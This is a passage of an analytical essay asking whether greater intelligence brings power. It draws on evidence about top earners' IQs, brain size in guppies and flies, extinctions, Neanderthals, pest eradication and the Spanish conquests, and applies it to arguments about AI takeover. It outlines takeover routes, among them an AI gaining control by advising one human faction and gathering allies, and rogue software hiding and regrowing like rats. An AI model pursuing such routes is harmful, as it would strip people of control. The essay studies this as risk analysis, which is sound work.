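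The pattern for pay is similar up to a point. In *The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability among Top Earners*, Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023) followed 59,000 men and found a strong overall relationship between cognitive test scores and wages. Above about €60,000 a year, average scores levelled off at roughly one standard deviation above the population mean (an IQ of about 115). The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than those just below them.

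If test scores alone decided who earned most, the top 1% of earners would also be the top 1% of scorers, and would average about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, an IQ of about 140. If scores and the logarithm of earnings both follow a bell curve, with a correlation of 0.4 between them, the top 1% of earners should average 0.4 × 2.7, or about 1.1 standard deviations above the mean. That is close to the actual figure, so the unremarkable average among top earners is what we should expect if cognitive ability is one important influence on earnings among several.

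The plateau is harder to explain this way, because under a constant correlation average ability should keep rising with income. Keuschnigg and colleagues suggest that family background and cumulative advantage matter most near the top of the income range. Some of the cleverest people may also choose research or other work that pays less. In either case, cognitive ability beyond a certain level does not seem to bring people much more money, at least within the human range.

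### Does power follow intelligence?

Grace uses evidence of this kind to challenge the idea that greater intelligence eventually defeats other advantages. She cites estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. Elected representatives are only slightly more intelligent than the public. Mensa, a society for people with very high test scores, "isn't a major force in the world". She also notes that writers and comedians, who win audiences by displaying their intelligence, become rich and famous more often than scientists and engineers, who use theirs to make decisions. If intelligence were so useful for strategy, she would expect people who use it to make decisions to do at least as well as people who display it.

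The Swedish figures suggest that most of the top 1% of earners do not have IQs above 130. This is evidence against one reader's reply that most very high earners probably have IQs above 130, which is beyond the range that studies usually measure.

Grace also separates two assumptions in the argument for AI takeover. The first is that a party with more control than its rival will tend to increase its share over time. The second is that a more intelligent party will increase its share even if its rival starts with more of everything else. She knows of no good reason to believe either. They also have opposite implications for AI takeover, since people now have nearly all the control and the first assumption alone implies that they will keep it.

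This is strong evidence against the view that intelligence is the main source of power among people, but weak evidence against the equal-resources claim, because people start with very unequal resources and most of them are not trying to rule anything. Mensa's members, for example, joined a social club, which doesn't show that they want power. The results for Swedish politicians and Patriot crews suggest that cognitive ability helps people who are competing for the same thing, though luck, wealth and personality may matter more.

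*AI Can't Beat Stupid*, an essay by Adam Elkus in The New Atlantis, argues that the cleverest people do not run the world because plans meet what the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz called friction. Most friction comes from other people, who misunderstand instructions, pursue their own interests and lie. Elkus's example is Vladimir Putin's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Putin planned it almost alone and relied on spies and officers who told him what he wanted to hear, so he was badly wrong about whether Ukrainians would fight. An AI system without a body would depend on other people even more, and Elkus thinks they would cheat it, just as Uber and Lyft drivers banded together to trick the companies' software into raising fares.

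Elkus is right that intelligence does not make other people obedient. The example of Putin shows less about the limits of intelligence, because a better planner might have partly avoided his mistake by checking whether his informants had reason to flatter him. People would also face friction if they tried to stop an AI system. Elkus points out how badly public health authorities did at getting Americans to wear masks during the Covid-19 pandemic, and a campaign to shut down a popular and profitable AI system might go no better.

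### Is the human range too narrow to tell us anything?

The usual reply to Grace's evidence is that all people have almost the same intelligence, so other traits decide who gains power. Height likewise wouldn't decide a basketball game between players who were all within a centimetre of each other. On this view, a much larger difference in intelligence could still be overwhelming.

Grace responds with the example of chess, where she puts the difference between the best and worst human players at about 2,000 Elo points, and the difference between amateur play and random moves at somewhere between 400 and 2,800. If the true figure is towards the lower end, the human range is wider than the gap between random moves and amateur play. By her dates, computers also took decades to cross the human range, reaching amateur level in the 1950s and beating the world champion in 1997.

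Her estimate of the gap below amateur play is too uncertain to settle the point, because it comes from guesses on a website. If that gap were 2,800 points, it would be larger than the human range. The gap above the best human supports her case better. Stockfish's estimated rating was only about 700 points above Magnus Carlsen's, so on the Elo scale the distance from a beginner to Carlsen is much greater than that from Carlsen to a machine that no human can beat on equal terms. People clearly differ enough at chess to show what a large lead in skill can do.

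But the chess range mostly reflects how much people have practised. In the guessing game, which was probably new to most of the students, the high-ability half led the other half by only about 80 Elo points even after nine rounds. That comparison leaves out the extremes, and the game involves a lot of luck. Still, it suggests that people differ much more in trained skills than in how well they handle something new. A chess grandmaster who wants political power has to start as a beginner, and nobody is as far ahead of other people at nearly every task as Carlsen is at chess. A superintelligence would by definition be far ahead at nearly every task.

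The reply seems partly right to me. We can't learn from human careers what a very large general lead would achieve, because no person has ever had one. This weakens Grace's evidence against the overriding claim, but it isn't evidence for the claim. IQ scores don't help with the extrapolation either, because they only rank people against each other and fit the ranks to a bell curve. An IQ of 200 would mean that a person was extraordinarily rare, but it wouldn't measure how much more that person could do.

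### Groups and nations

The economist Garett Jones argues in *Hive Mind* (2015) that studies of individuals miss most of the effects of cognitive ability. A person's test score predicts their income only modestly, but a nation's average score predicts its prosperity much better. He thinks the benefits of ability spill over to other people, because groups with higher scores cooperate more, save more and choose better policies. Richard Trevithick, for example, built the first high-pressure steam engines but died poor, while engines like his helped Britain grow rich.

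*IQ in the Production Function* (Jones and Schneider, 2010) used the wages of immigrants to the United States to estimate how much of the link between national IQ and national income comes from individual ability. Each additional point in the average IQ of an immigrant's home country predicted about 1% higher wages. If IQ affected national income only by raising individual wages, differences in average IQ would explain about a sixth of the income inequality between countries. National IQ and national income are much more closely related than that, so Jones and Schneider conclude that ability matters more for groups than for individuals.

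The national data are the weakest part of this argument. Many economists have used national IQ scores compiled by the psychologist Richard Lynn and the political scientist Tatu Vanhanen. The scores for many poor countries come from small or unrepresentative samples, and where a country had no tests, Lynn and Vanhanen used figures from its neighbours. Wicherts, Dolan and van der Maas reviewed the African studies in 2010 and concluded that Lynn and Vanhanen's averages for sub-Saharan Africa were much too low, partly because they had left out samples with higher scores. Tests designed in rich countries may also measure something different in people with little schooling.

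International school tests such as PISA use larger and better samples, and their results also correlate with economic growth. But the correlation doesn't show which causes which. Wealth pays for schools, food and medicine, all of which raise test scores, and average scores rose substantially in many countries during the twentieth century as living conditions improved. Good government could also raise both scores and incomes. I would not rely on any figure for how much a point of national IQ is worth.

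The laboratory evidence is much better on this question, because Proto and colleagues decided who played with whom. Their students' earnings depended on the scores of the people they played with, which is a small-scale version of the spillover Jones describes. The results from the Army communications teams also suggest a spillover, but they don't separate the effect of working with able people from the effect of being able oneself.

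Grace similarly argues from history that people are powerful mainly because they share discoveries and build on earlier ones. A person twice as clever as everyone else therefore gets a larger share of the same technology, not technology twice as good. Her example is the Manhattan Project, which took about a hundred thousand people several years even with the help of John von Neumann, one of the most gifted mathematicians of the century. On this argument, we should not expect an AI system somewhat cleverer than any person to outdo a whole society by itself.

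However, developers can run many copies of one system, and Grace herself guesses that AI systems would be better than people at coordinating and at absorbing what humanity already knows. She adds that their power would still depend on the positions and rights people gave them.

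## Biology: brains, survival and the human record against other species

Species differ in intelligence far more than people do. Biologists can also breed animals for a mental ability over many generations and see how they fare, which nobody could do with people.

### Animals bred for learning or for larger brains

Mery and Kawecki (2003), in *A fitness cost of learning ability in Drosophila melanogaster*, studied fruit flies bred in the laboratory for learning ability. In each generation, researchers gave the flies two fruit-flavoured foods to lay eggs on, one made bitter with quinine. They then offered both flavours without quinine and bred from the eggs laid on the flavour that had not been bitter. The flies became better learners, but their larvae became worse than those of unselected flies at competing for scarce food.

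The trade-off runs in the other direction too. Burger, Kolß and colleagues (2008), in *Learning ability and longevity*, found that long-lived flies were almost 40% worse at learning when young, though the difference disappeared with age. *Reduced learning ability as a consequence of evolutionary adaptation to nutritional stress* (2008) reports that flies that adapted to poor food also became worse at learning. But competition for mates can favour learning. Male fruit flies normally fight off rivals to mate, and The New York Times (2014) described an experiment in which males became worse at learning after a few dozen generations of enforced monogamy.

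Fast learning does not do as much harm in every species. *What are the costs of learning?* compared wasps bred for fast learning with ordinary ones and found no difference in lifespan, fat reserves or number of eggs. But the wasps gradually lost their learning advantage once the researchers stopped selecting for it, which suggests a small disadvantage that these measures missed. *The quick are the dead* found that pheasants in the wild lived longer if they were slow to drop a learned rule after the reward had moved.

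This evidence is consistent with the equal-resources claim, which is about sides that start with comparable resources. An animal has a limited supply of food, and nerve tissue uses a lot of energy, so a larva that uses more energy on its brain probably has less left for growing and feeding, and competes with fewer resources than its rivals. But the experiments show that evolution can favour the less intelligent animal when the drawbacks of intelligence outweigh its benefits.

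A larger experiment tested whether brains help animals escape from an enemy. Kotrschal, Buechel and colleagues (2015), in *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat*, used guppies (small tropical fish) that they had bred for brains that were large or small for their body size. Within three generations, the two kinds differed in brain size by up to 14%, and the large-brained fish did better on tests of cognitive ability. The researchers built six artificial streams with deep pools and shallow refuges, and put 800 guppies in each, with equal numbers of each sex and brain type. After six quiet weeks, they added a pike cichlid, a fish that hunts guppies, to each stream. They counted the guppies every week and stopped at week 20, when these proportions were still alive:

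| | Large-brained | Small-brained |
|---|---|---|
| **Females** | 50.2% | 43.6% |
| **Males** | 38.3% | 40.0% |

Large-brained females were about 15% more likely to survive than small-brained ones (50.2/43.6). The small difference in survival between large-brained and small-brained males could easily have been chance. Large-brained males are more colourful, and Kotrschal and colleagues suggest that this made them easier for the predator to see and cancelled any benefit from their brains.

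van der Bijl, Thyselius and colleagues (2015), in *Brain size affects the behavioural response to predators in female guppies*, found a possible reason for the females' advantage. Guppies often swim up to a predator to inspect it, which is dangerous, and large-brained females spent less time doing this. Brain size made no difference to how males behaved towards the predator.

In a later experiment, *Predation impacts brain allometry in female guppies (Poecilia reticulata)*, Vega-Trejo, Vila-Pouca and colleagues (2022) left about 180 ordinary guppies at a time with a pike cichlid until only about 15% remained. They compared the survivors with guppies that could see and smell the predator but were protected from it in clear tanks. Among large females, the survivors had bigger brains for their size than the protected fish, but among small females, the survivors had smaller ones. Again there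 was no effect in males. Vega-Trejo and colleagues also cite killifish in Trinidad, whose males have evolved smaller brains in places with predators.

Large brains have other drawbacks for guppies, including smaller guts and fewer offspring. A larger brain helped female guppies outlive other guppies, but the pike cichlids were still the predators, and they ate more than half of all the guppies in the first experiment. Vega-Trejo and colleagues mention a comparison of fish species in which prey typically had larger brains for their size than their predators.

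### Brain size and survival in new places

People have released animals into new countries for centuries, deliberately or by accident, and have often recorded whether the animals survived. *Big brains, enhanced cognition, and response of birds to novel environments* (Sol, Duncan and colleagues, 2005) used records of more than 600 such introductions and found that bird species with larger brains for their body mass were more likely to establish themselves. *Brain Size Predicts the Success of Mammal Species Introduced into Novel Environments* (Sol, Bacher and colleagues, 2008) found the same for mammals, which formed lasting populations in 343 of 446 attempts.

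In the mammal study, the number of animals released was the most reliable predictor of success. Relative brain size still predicted success after the researchers accounted for this, and there was weaker evidence that being able to live in many habitats did too. This roughly fits the equal-resources claim, since both numbers and intelligence seem to matter. But these animals were mostly struggling with hunger, weather and unfamiliar predators, not with one opponent trying to keep them out.

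*Smart Moves* extends the pattern to introduced amphibians and reptiles. Larger-brained species did better in six of seven regions of the world, but smaller-brained ones did better in Australasia, perhaps because food is scarcer there. *Inter-Individual Variability in Fear of Humans and Relative Brain Size* links relative brain size to which bird species have moved into cities.

Brain size doesn't predict success in every group of introduced species. Practical Fishkeeping's *Brain size not important for invasive species* describes John Drake's analysis of 39 introduced fish species, which found that success depended on fecundity and how much parents invested in their young, but not on brain size. *Patterns and Factors Influencing Parrot (Order: Psittaciformes) Success* found no evidence that larger-brained parrots were more likely to establish breeding populations in the United States. Only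 the time since people first introduced the species made a clear difference. Parrots all have fairly large brains for birds, so the differences between them may be too small to matter.

Large brains can also put a species at greater risk of extinction. In 2016, Alejandro Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues studied 474 mammal species using path analysis, which separates a trait's direct effect from effects that work through other traits. They found no direct effect of relative brain size on extinction risk across mammals. But species with larger brains had longer pregnancies, weaned their young later and had smaller litters, all of which made them more vulnerable. A species that breeds slowly takes a long time to recover when people hunt it or clear its habitat. Among primates, larger brains were also directly linked to higher risk.

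### Why brain size is an imperfect measure

These studies use brain size because it is easy to measure, and few researchers have given hundreds of species the same mental tests. Brain size is a crude substitute for intelligence. An elephant's brain, for example, weighs about three times as much as a person's.

Most of the researchers adjust for body size because larger animals generally have larger brains. In the mammal data that Sol and colleagues used, brain mass rose with roughly the two-thirds power of body mass, so an animal eight times as heavy as another should have a brain about four times as heavy (8^(2/3) = 4). If its brain is six times as heavy, it has a large brain for its size.

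Adjusting brain size for body size can change the result. Relative brain size predicted which introduced mammals settled successfully, while absolute brain size did not. Yet Robert Deaner and colleagues found in 2007 that absolute brain size was the better guide to cognitive ability among non-human primates. Relative brain size may therefore reflect something other than intelligence.

Brains of the same size can also differ in their makeup. Parrots and crows have very densely packed neurons, and can solve problems that mammals with much heavier brains cannot. The relative size of different brain parts varies too, and an animal may have a large brain because it has an excellent sense of smell or fine muscle control. Sol and colleagues defend using the size of the whole brain, arguing that coping with a new environment draws on perception, movement and reasoning together. That is a good reason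 to think brain size matters for survival, but a weaker reason to treat it as a measure of intelligence.

The breeding experiments partly avoid this problem because researchers tested how well the animals learned, but they involve only small differences within one species. Comparisons across species cover larger differences but measure intelligence poorly. Humans are the only species whose lead in intelligence is both very large and undisputed.

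### The loss of the large mammals

In 2014, Christopher Sandom and colleagues counted 177 species of large mammal (10 kg or more) that disappeared from the world or from a whole continent between 132,000 and 1,000 years ago. They included mammoths, giant ground sloths and sabre-toothed cats. The researchers compared the losses in each country with changes in its climate and with how long humans and their extinct relatives had lived there. Losses were mildest in sub-Saharan Africa, where large animals had evolved alongside human ancestors, and worst in Australia and the Americas, where the first people to arrive were already skilled hunters. Climate had at most a weak effect, and only in Eurasia.

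Later work has mostly supported this conclusion. In a 2024 review, Jens-Christian Svenning and colleagues also attributed most of the losses to people, and reported that only 11 of 57 species of plant-eater weighing at least a tonne survive. Mathew Stewart and colleagues reached a different conclusion about North America in 2021. They estimated human and large-animal populations over time from the number of radiocarbon-dated remains, and found that the animals' decline coincided with a cold period about 13,000 years ago rather than with human population growth. Dated remains are a rough guide to population, so this doesn't settle the matter, but climate probably made some species easier for people to wipe out.

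Hunters could cause an extinction without a brilliant plan. Suppose a mammoth population can grow by at most 3% a year, and people kill 5% of it each year. The population shrinks by about 2% a year, which halves it in about 35 years and leaves around a thousandth of it after 350. Nobody would have noticed much change from one year to the next. The hunters' intelligence mattered because it gave them spears, fire and ways of working together, which let them kill animals that no other predator of their size could.

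The pattern across continents shows that experience of an opponent also matters. African elephants and rhinoceroses had millions of years to adapt as their predators slowly became more dangerous. Animals in the Americas had no time to evolve a fear of people, who already had good weapons when they arrived. People would be more like the American animals if a superintelligence appeared suddenly, and more like the African ones if AI systems improved slowly enough for people to adjust to each stage.

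### Neanderthals

Neanderthals would be a better test of the equal-resources claim than mammoths, because they were also people. They made tools, used fire, hunted large animals and had brains about as large as ours. They disappeared about 40,000 years ago, within several thousand years of modern humans spreading through Europe, and researchers still disagree about why.

One explanation is that modern humans were cleverer, perhaps because they had better language or planned further ahead. In 2014, Paola Villa and Wil Roebroeks reviewed the archaeological evidence for such claims and concluded that it did not show Neanderthals to be inferior. The timing also gives reason to doubt that modern humans had always had a decisive mental advantage. They were living in what is now Israel about 100,000 years ago, but Neanderthals later lived in the same region, and modern humans did not take over Europe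 until about 50,000 years ago.

Population size may have mattered more than intelligence. Neanderthals lived in small, scattered groups, and their DNA shows considerable inbreeding. Krist Vaesen and colleagues found in 2019 that inbreeding and random variation in births and deaths could have been enough to wipe out such small populations without any competition. A larger, better-connected population can also keep more inventions in use, so modern humans might have had better tools without being cleverer as individuals. Other researchers emphasise sudden climate changes, or diseases that modern humans brought with them.

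Oren Kolodny and Marcus Feldman showed in 2017 how modern humans could have replaced Neanderthals without any advantage. In their model, bands of both kinds die out at random, and a band of either kind is equally likely to fill the gap. New bands of modern humans occasionally arrive from Africa, but no new Neanderthals arrive. The number of Neanderthal bands drifts up and down until it reaches zero, and then it can't recover. Neanderthals may not have disappeared this way, but because they could have, their disappearance alone isn't evidence of a difference in ability.

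Calling the Neanderthals' disappearance a defeat may also be misleading. Neanderthals and modern humans had children together, and most people whose ancestors lived outside Africa have about 1–2% Neanderthal DNA. Some Neanderthal groups might have been absorbed rather than driven out. Until researchers can tell these explanations apart, the disappearance provides very little evidence about what greater intelligence achieves.

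### Great apes

Living apes have also fared badly, and there is much less doubt that humans are responsible. In 2018, Samantha Strindberg and colleagues estimated that about 360,000 western lowland gorillas remained, more than earlier counts had suggested, but that their number was falling by 2.7% a year. At that rate it would halve in about 26 years. The main causes are hunting, disease and forest loss.

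Gorillas lost their forest because people wanted meat, timber and farmland. Almost nobody set out to defeat the gorillas, so their loss is a poor example of victory in open conflict, but it shows that a weaker species can lose nearly everything without the stronger one bearing it any ill will. Mountain gorillas also show how much a weaker species can depend on the stronger one's goodwill. Their number has grown to more than 1,000 because people guard them, treat their injuries and pay to see them.

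The Ebola virus has recently been the leading cause of gorilla deaths in some areas. In 2006, Magdalena Bermejo and colleagues estimated that an outbreak had killed about 5,000 gorillas in and around one sanctuary in the Republic of Congo. The virus, which has no intelligence, killed them faster than most hunters could.

### Rats, insects and microbes

People have tried hard to wipe out some species that are still thriving, such as rats. Success in eradicating them depends heavily on the location. Dena Spatz and colleagues (2022) collected records of 1,550 attempts to remove invasive vertebrates, mostly rodents, from 998 islands, and 88% of the attempts succeeded. An island has a boundary, so a team that drops poison over all of it can reach every rat before new ones arrive.

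Nobody has managed this in a large city. In 2025, Jonathan Richardson and colleagues examined records from 16 cities and found that rat sightings were rising in 11 of them. City rats have plenty of food and hiding places, and poisoning them everywhere would endanger children and pets. Killing most of them isn't enough. If a campaign kills 99% of 10,000 rats, and the remaining 100 can quadruple each year, the population will be back to 10,000 in a little over three years.

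Insects breed faster and are harder to find, but people have occasionally beaten them by using the insects' own behaviour. The screwworm is a fly whose maggots eat the flesh of living cattle. Females usually mate only once, so American scientists released huge numbers of sterile males. Suppose a population has a million wild males and would normally grow fivefold in each generation. If people release nine million sterile males, only one female in ten finds a fertile mate, and the population halves. If they release nine million more in each later generation, the number of wild males changes like this:

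| Generation | Wild males | Share of females with a fertile mate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 10% |
| 1 | 500,000 | 5% |
| 2 | about 130,000 | 1.4% |
| 3 | about 9,500 | 0.1% |
| 4 | about 50 | almost none |

Releasing sterile males becomes more effective as a pest population shrinks, because they outnumber the remaining wild males by more each time, whereas poison usually becomes less efficient as the survivors become harder to find. People used this method to clear the screwworm from the United States and then from Central America as far south as Panama. The screwworm has since spread back north into Mexico, so even this success needed constant maintenance. Attempts to eradicate malaria in the 1950s and 1960s failed in much of the tropics, partly because mosquitoes evolved resistance to the insecticide DDT, and the disease still kills about 600,000 people a year.

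Bacteria are the hardest opponents because they evolve during a single illness. Suppose one bacterium in 100 million has a mutation that protects it from an antibiotic. An infection with a billion bacteria will contain about ten resistant ones before the patient takes the first pill. The drug kills the rest and leaves those ten to multiply. Christopher Murray and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet* in 2022 that drug-resistant bacteria directly caused 1.27 million deaths in 2019.

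Doctors can respond by giving two drugs at once. If resistance to each drug requires a separate mutation with the same odds, only one bacterium in 10¹⁶ will have both. The chance that a billion bacteria include one is about one in ten million. Doctors use this approach against tuberculosis, and it works well when patients take all the drugs. When patients stop early, or take only one drug, bacteria can become resistant to the drugs one at a time.

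In these fights, bacteria find good moves without reasoning. Mutation produces an enormous number of variations, and the drug removes the ones that fail. In Stahl's model of evolving players, unthinking players could do as well as clever ones if earlier rounds had weeded out bad habits, and bacteria can go through many such rounds in a day. People do best when they can block the search altogether, by using several drugs or by vaccinating everyone the disease could reach. Such vaccination had eradicated smallpox by 1980. It helped that smallpox infected only humans and that nearly everyone who caught it had an obvious rash.

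The survival of rats and bacteria is a serious objection to the universal form of the overriding claim. People are far more intelligent than bacteria, and bacteria's numbers and fast reproduction are still enough for them to survive. But bacteria survive without ruling anyone. Few people would call it a success if humanity survived an AI takeover only as rats survive in New York.

People also have few of the qualities that protect pests. Like the mammals that people wiped out, they are large, easy to find and slow to reproduce, with about 25 years between generations. AI systems would be more like pests, because software can copy itself quickly, hide in many places and grow back from a single surviving copy. Removing a rogue system from the world's computers might be hard for the same reasons as removing rats from a city. But people, unlike mammoths, can reason about their enemy and spread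 out deliberately.

### Human power came long after human brains

Intelligence alone does not seem to explain why people dominate other animals. If it did, we would expect a species with human brains to have dominated from the start. Our species is at least 200,000 years old, but it has had writing for only about 5,000 years and farming for about 12,000, so people lived without farms for around 94% of their history.

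*Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* uses this kind of evidence against the gorilla comparison and the similar comparison with chimpanzees. It points out that humans against chimpanzees is a sample of one, and looks at other species of different intelligence that live together. Chimpanzees share forests with leopards but don't control them, and leopards sometimes kill chimpanzees. The essay finds no general tendency for the most intelligent animal in a region to control it. Grace makes a similar point with elephants, which have no obvious control over gnats and no more control over the environment than gnats do.

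Elephants and gnats barely compete, so that example shows only that greater intelligence doesn't automatically make a species rule over others. Chimpanzees and leopards are a better example because they do come into conflict. But leopards have teeth, claws and are much stronger hunters, so the two don't have equal resources. The example counts against the idea that a modest lead in intelligence outweighs every other advantage.

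The essay suggests that humans crossed some threshold that other animals did not, most likely cumulative culture, in which each generation learns what earlier ones discovered and adds to it. In Grace's example, Alice, a Stone Age genius, may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob, an ordinary twenty-first-century American, can order drinks from the other side of the world. Bob's power comes from the intelligence of millions of other people, and very little from his own. Grace argues that human-level intelligence achieves almost nothing without inherited culture, and that people needed millions of lifetimes to invent rope.

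A simple model shows how culture can produce a threshold. Suppose a group makes d discoveries in each generation and passes on a share s of everything it knows. Its stock of knowledge then levels off at:

K = d / (1 − s)

The stock levels off at 2d if each generation passes on half of what it knows, and at 100d if it passes on 99%. That improvement in copying multiplies the stock by 50, while making everyone twice as inventive would only double it. The model leaves out that old discoveries help people make new ones, which would make the difference larger. Two species whose individuals solve problems about equally well on their own could therefore end up with very different technology.

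One commenter on the essay cites evidence for this from anthropologist Joseph Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success*. Chimpanzees do better than people on some tests of working memory, and get closer to the best strategy in games that require random choices, such as matching pennies. Because they didn't know how to find or prepare the food, European explorers with large brains and good educations died in places where local people lived comfortably. Some small, isolated societies forgot how to make complex things such as boats, as the model predicts for groups that become worse at passing on knowledge.

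Another commenter quotes a stronger claim from David Chapman's book *Better without AI*, that "for hundreds of thousands of years humans were not more powerful than chimpanzees". Chapman attributes the later rise in human power to cultural evolution and says nobody knows much about how intelligence contributes to technology.

Chapman is too dismissive of early humans. People had reached Australia by boat and begun to wipe out its largest animals tens of thousands of years before anyone planted a crop, and chimpanzees have done nothing of the kind. Culture also depends on intelligence, because accurate copying, teaching and language require mental abilities that chimpanzees have only to a small degree. A chimpanzee brought up in a human family doesn't learn to read or build boats. The long delay before humans became dominant shows that their brains weren't enough by themselves, but they may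 well have been necessary.

### What AI systems would inherit

An AI system would not need 200,000 years to build up a culture, because developers train it on ours. One commenter on the essay notes that language models are already trained on far more text than anyone could read.

AI systems may also be better at passing knowledge on. Human experts take 20 or 30 years to train, and when they die, their apprentices have picked up only part of what they knew. A trained AI system is a file that a computer can copy exactly in minutes. If one copy learns a useful skill and its developers save the change, every later copy can have it. In the model of culture, this puts s very close to 1, and if s is exactly 1, the stock of knowledge never levels off. An AI system could also combine findings from fields whose experts never talk to each other.

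This reply seems to defeat the argument from delay, but it does not show that AI systems would be as far above people as people are above chimpanzees. The essay's author suspects that the big difference is between a species that accumulates knowledge and one that hardly does, and that getting better at accumulating it may matter less. Another commenter argues that AI systems could only do the same thing faster, but speed might be enough. A third commenter imagines someone who wakes for one day each month while everyone else carries on. For that person the world would move 30 times as fast, ten years of other people's work would arrive in four months of waking life, and the changes would soon be overwhelming.

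Grace raises two further doubts. The first is that some knowledge isn't written down. People learn it through habits, by working beside each other, or from objects such as factories, whose owners may not know how everything in them works. AI systems could learn much of this too, but probably only if people let them into the workplaces. The second doubt is about who would own the systems' discoveries. Grace expects moderately superhuman systems to sell their work into the human economy, as most people do, rather than build a separate stock of technology. People could then use the discoveries too, and the money would go to the systems' owners.

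A gorilla can't use a rifle or read a medical textbook, so human progress gave gorillas nothing to defend themselves with. Unlike gorillas, people could use many of the tools that AI systems invented, including other AI systems, provided that the inventors shared them and people still understood them well enough to notice a trap.

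## Wars and conquests between unequal sides

When one people conquers another, the outcome reflects differences in technology, organisation, information and strategy, and is not evidence that the conquerors were more intelligent. Nobody measured either side's abilities, and military advantages have shifted between peoples far too quickly for inborn differences to explain them. For example, Muslim rulers governed parts of Spain for centuries, and the last of them surrendered only 27 years before a Spanish force landed in Mexico.

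These wars are still relevant to the overriding claim because the two sides often started with very unequal resources. They can show the extent to which better planning, diplomacy and equipment make up for having fewer people and less money, though it is usually hard to tell which of these advantages mattered most.

### Three small invading forces

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, brought the Spanish and Portuguese conquests of the early 1500s into the debate about AI takeover with an essay for AI Impacts.

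Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people, over 200,000 of them in its island capital, Tenochtitlan. Cortés destroyed his ships so that his men could not retreat, the kind of commitment Schelling described. On the way inland he fought some local peoples and allied with others who resented Aztec rule. The emperor let Cortés into the capital, and Cortés took the emperor hostage and ruled through him.

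Cortés's expedition was illegal, and in 1520 a force twice the size of his arrived under Pánfilo de Narváez to arrest him. Cortés marched to the coast, defeated Narváez in a surprise attack and enlisted the survivors. When he returned to the Aztec capital, its people were rising against the men he had left there. The emperor died (accounts disagree about who killed him), and the Spaniards fought their way out with heavy losses. Cortés came back in May 1521 with about 1,000 Spanish troops, 13 boats and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies. They defeated the Aztecs, who had 80,000 to 300,000 warriors and 400 boats.

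Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during an epidemic and just as a civil war was ending. He invited the victorious emperor, Atahualpa, to a meeting, ambushed his retinue and captured him. For months the Incas obeyed orders that Atahualpa gave as a prisoner. Pizarro then killed him, allied with some Inca generals, took the capital and ruled through puppet emperors. One of them, Manco Inca, rebelled and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but he could not retake the capital. Inca resistance ended in 1572.

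In 1506, Afonso de Albuquerque helped the king of Portugal plan to seize the ports that controlled trade in the Indian Ocean. He usually had about a thousand soldiers, and in several battles his enemies had more cannons than he did. No epidemic or civil war helped him. In 1513 he failed to take Aden, near the entrance to the Red Sea, and spices continued to reach Egypt by that route, so Kokotajlo is too generous in saying that Afonso had completed the plan by then.

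### What Kokotajlo infers

Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can occasionally conquer a large part of the world quickly, even if it starts with a tiny share of the world's resources, knows little about the place it is invading and is fighting itself. He thinks the invaders' technology and cunning were only somewhat better than their opponents'.

Kokotajlo doubts that technology explains everything. He does not think 500 local warriors would have taken over Mexico if Cortés had given them his weapons, trained them and gone home. He guesses, as a non-expert, that the invaders also had better strategy and diplomacy because they had experience of conquest. The Spanish had already conquered the Canary Islands, and the Portuguese had been seizing ports and building forts around Africa for about a century. Pizarro could copy what Cortés had done, but the Incas had no idea what had happened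 to the Aztecs.

Experience of this kind builds skill at one sort of conflict, much as flying hours do for a pilot. Kokotajlo acknowledges that no AI system would have taken over a world before, but suggests that greater intelligence might bring the same benefits as experience.

In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo says he was answering people who imagine an AI system that starts in one laboratory with almost no money. They reason that it would need godlike abilities to become stronger than the rest of the world combined. He thinks this misunderstands how takeovers work. A conqueror has to convince people to obey, partly by looking like a better bet than rival rulers. Each victory brings allies for the next one, so the conqueror never has to fight everyone at once. An AI system might likewise advise one human faction in a conflict and end up as its real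 ruler.

The figures for the last assault on Tenochtitlan support this account. By May 1521 the two armies may well have been about the same size, and Kokotajlo estimates that 98% of Cortés's army was native. Lanchester's laws would give such a force, with horses and cannons, a good chance. The odds look like thousands to one only if 500 Spaniards are compared with an empire of millions. Cortés spent about two years gathering his army before this assault, so his victory does not show that skill can defeat overwhelming numbers in battle.

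### Allies, disease and civil war

How much credit the Spaniards deserve for this depends on why so many people joined them. Gardiner argues in *The Aztec Empire*, an article in an undergraduate history journal, that Aztec rule was efficient but easy to break. The Aztecs left local rulers in charge of conquered cities, collected tribute and relied on fear of their army to keep order. This worked well while nobody looked capable of beating them, but its main weakness was defection. The nearby state of Tlaxcala, which became Cortés's most important ally, had resisted Aztec invasions since the 1480s but had too few warriors to win alone.

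Tlaxcala saw the Spaniards as useful recruits in an old war. Other peoples who hated paying tribute were also looking for help against the strongest power in the region. Cortés had to recognise this opportunity, but it existed before he arrived. Even a brilliant commander would probably have failed if he had landed among contented subjects.

Yet the Spaniards ended up in charge, not the Tlaxcalans. Kokotajlo asks why no local ruler played the Spanish factions against each other and won. He attributes this partly to the invaders' diplomatic skill and mostly to other causes he does not specify. One likely cause is that Spain could replace a lost army by sending more men and weapons across the Atlantic, while no Mexican ruler could reach Spain.

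The advantage in technology also seems larger than Kokotajlo allows. The Aztecs had no horses, steel or cannons, though their cloth armour was almost as good as Spanish armour and more comfortable, so many Spanish soldiers switched to it. The 13 boats also mattered a great deal. Tenochtitlan had to import much of its food, as well as its drinking water, because Lake Texcoco's water was unsafe to drink. Gardiner points out that such a city would starve once it lost control of the lake and the causeways.

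Disease is the most common objection to Kokotajlo's argument. People in the Americas had no immunity to smallpox, and one of his readers cited Jared Diamond's *Guns, Germs, and Steel* to argue that epidemics gave the Spanish their advantage. Kokotajlo replied that smallpox arrived with the force sent to arrest Cortés, after Cortés had taken the emperor hostage, and that it killed his allies as well as his enemies. Cortés still had to fight a huge army of determined defenders at the final siege. Disease played no part in Afonso's victories.

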